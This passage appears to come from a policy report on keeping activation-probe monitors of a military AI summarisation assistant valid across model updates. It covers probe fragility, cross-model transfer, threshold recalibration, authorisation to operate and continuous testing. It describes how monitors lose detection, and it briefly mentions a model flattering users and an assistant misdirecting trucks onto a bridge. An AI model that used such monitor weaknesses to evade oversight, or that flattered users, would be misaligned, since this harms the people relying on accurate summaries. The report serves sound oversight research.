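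In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how well probes rank inputs (AUC) instead of how they perform at a set threshold. Storing a model's weights with fewer digits lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases, while further training did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones were the least fragile. Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the model still contained the information but represented it differently.

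Other results are more encouraging. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes from four base models to successors trained from them. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet on the main test the AUC changed by no more than 0.027. This is compatible with Shire and Kim's findings, because AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, and a probe that keeps its ranking may still need a new threshold.

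Moving a probe to another company's model is much harder. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between a Llama and a Mistral model of the same width and depth, and the probes did no better than chance. They then described each input by its distances from a shared set of examples, which gives every model the same list of measurements. Probes trained on these distances kept, on average, at least 85% of their advantage over chance when moved to another model. But a probe that predicted whether answers to mathematics problems would be right was nearly useless on one new model, although a probe trained on that model worked.

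*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) used unlabelled text to map one model's activity onto another's. Transferred probes for properties of the input, such as whether a prompt is harmful, kept at least 94% of their advantage over chance on most of the main tasks. The AUC of a probe that predicted whether the model would change its answer to please the user fell from 0.82 to 0.62. The invented monitor also detects something the model does, so it would probably transfer poorly. The observer arrangement might do better, because the fault is a property of the observer's input, the finished summary.

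### A retest sequence

Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's software guidance gives little direction on when a changed model needs retraining, so the program needs its own sequence of steps.

1. **Identify the change.** The testers compare the new version's weights, settings and surrounding software with the old ones. Settings matter because the Mistral update that halved detection also changed how the model handles long text. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any further training by default.
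2. **Compare behaviour.** Both versions summarise the same stored reports, including the ones that caused earlier faults, and analysts check a random sample of statements from each.
3. **Revalidate the monitor.** The testers first run the old probe and threshold on the new version and count the flags. They then measure detection with new cases, as they did in the initial validation, and reset the threshold or refit the probe if necessary.
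4. **Repeat selected mission tests.** A change in how the model reads long reports calls for another very busy day with analysts, but probably not another 20-day exercise.
5. **Approve or roll back.** The program manager decides, with advice from the test agency. The Army has to keep the old model, probe and threshold together, because restoring only the model would leave it with the wrong monitor.

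Counting flags in the third step takes little effort and is informative. In Shire and Kim's first group of updates, counting flags on stored harmless prompts detected 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUC. The count also correctly indicated no such change in 89% of the other cases.

Moving the threshold until it again flagged 1% of the stored prompts brought the false-alarm rate back almost exactly to its target, but the share of harmful prompts caught then ranged from 35% to 72%. The stored prompts also had to be free of harmful ones. When ten of the 1,000 were harmful prompts chosen for their high scores, the new threshold caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

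The Army would have to store reports rather than harmless statements, because its monitor reads the model's activity while the model writes. The new version would then write its own statements about those reports, and these would have no labels. If 2% of them were unsupported, a threshold that flagged the highest-scoring 1% would miss at least half the errors, however good the probe was. This problem would be negligible if there were only 10 errors in 100,000 statements, but testers would then have to read about 290,000 statements to find 29 natural errors, so they would have to induce errors to measure detection.

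### Authorisation to operate

A new system also needs security approval, called authorisation to operate, before it can run on a military network. The program office works out how much damage a breach could do, chooses security controls to match and puts them in place. An assessor checks the controls, and an authorising official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

The authorisation covers particular people and software doing a particular mission, according to *Outpaced*, Carroll's (2026) study of the process. A logistics unit that wanted the same assistant for a different job would need a separate authorisation. An industry working group says a first authorisation takes six months to three years (FedTech, 2025), but Carroll looked for reliable data on these times and found none. The working group's guide, ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate Implementation Playbook* (2025),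 notes that programs often have to freeze updates and patches during the review to keep their documents accurate.

Continuous authorisation lets an organisation release updates without a new approval each time, as long as they stay within agreed risk limits. The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* require an existing authorisation with no serious findings, automated monitoring, active defence against attacks and control over where software components come from. When monitoring raises an alert, the cybersecurity provider and the assessor investigate. If the problem exceeds the agreed limits, they can start a review, and the chief information security officer may revoke the continuous authorisation. The system can then return to its original authorisation if the official who granted it agrees.

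*The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management* (Sivesind, 2025) reports that the Pentagon announced a new construct in late 2025 to replace the framework behind these approvals. In August 2026, Carroll still described the old framework as governing. GovCIO's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has said both the framework and the authorisation process are being overhauled.

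Security monitoring looks for intruders, vulnerable software and unauthorised changes, but it doesn't show that a model behaves as intended. When the assistant moves parked trucks onto a bridge, no security rule has been broken, because an authorised user is running an approved model on a secure server. An update can also pass every security scan and still halve the monitor's detection rate. Kapusta and colleagues warn that security, safety and performance reviews are traditionally separate, so a team that tests for break-ins may never check whether a slightly altered input misleads the model.

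The program could still add the monitor's daily flag count to the security dashboard, with its own limits. Someone responsible for the accuracy of the summaries would have to set and maintain those limits, because a security officer has no particular reason to know how many flags are normal.

### Updating quickly or waiting for the retest

Delaying fixes can do serious harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software was the reason "a bunch of civilians had died", while fixes for known problems awaited authorisation. Freezing patches also leaves known security holes open.

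Schmidt and Guertin, both former directors of the operational test office, argue for testing in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026). They warn that one faulty update can cause failures across connected systems, and that each fix requires a check that it has not broken anything else. They also cite a Defense Science Board study that found a widening gap between the speed of fielding and the capacity to test.

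For the assistant, the answer depends heavily on the monitor. Suppose the old version makes 10 unsupported statements a day and the monitor catches 95% of them, so about 0.5 a day reach commanders undetected. A new version makes only five, but if the monitor's detection rate halves, about 2.6 a day get through, five times as many as before. If the monitor works equally well on the new version, only 0.25 a day get through, and each day of waiting to field it does harm.

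The Army should therefore hold back a new model at least until it has revalidated the monitor, despite the Pentagon's 30-day target. It could then release the model to a few units while the mission tests continue. Security patches that don't change the model or its settings can go out after a quick comparison of outputs. If the old version has a fault that endangers people, the Army may be right to replace it at once, provided it tells analysts to check every statement and not rely on the monitor.

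### Continuous testing

Carroll proposes that programs pay for automated AI red teams, which would attack a system continuously throughout its life. Once a system met its most important security controls, this testing would replace much of the remaining checklist. Carroll acknowledges that the collected findings would be valuable to an enemy and that staff might trust the automated results too much. The testing would look for security flaws, so it wouldn't catch ordinary false statements.

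A simple way to test the monitor continuously would be to have the assistant summarise the same 25 sets of stored reports every night. The summaries would contain about 1,000 statements, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about ten flags. A night with 150 flags, or none, would reveal a change even if the vendor had not announced one.

Schmidt and Guertin want more automated testing, simulation and independent oversight. They also want valid results from developmental testing to count towards operational findings. They caution that many of the automated tools are still close to prototypes. The simulation for testing the F-35 fighter became a trusted tool only after the program had produced more than 1,000 aircraft.

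Published military experience is mostly with conventional software. The Navy updated the Aegis combat system on a ship at sea in 2024. In an experiment with Project Overmatch, a Navy effort to connect its forces, the Navy delivered a capability quickly through over-the-air updates, but checking that it worked with other systems at scale was complex and slow. There seems to be no published account of a military program revalidating a probe after each new version of a language model.
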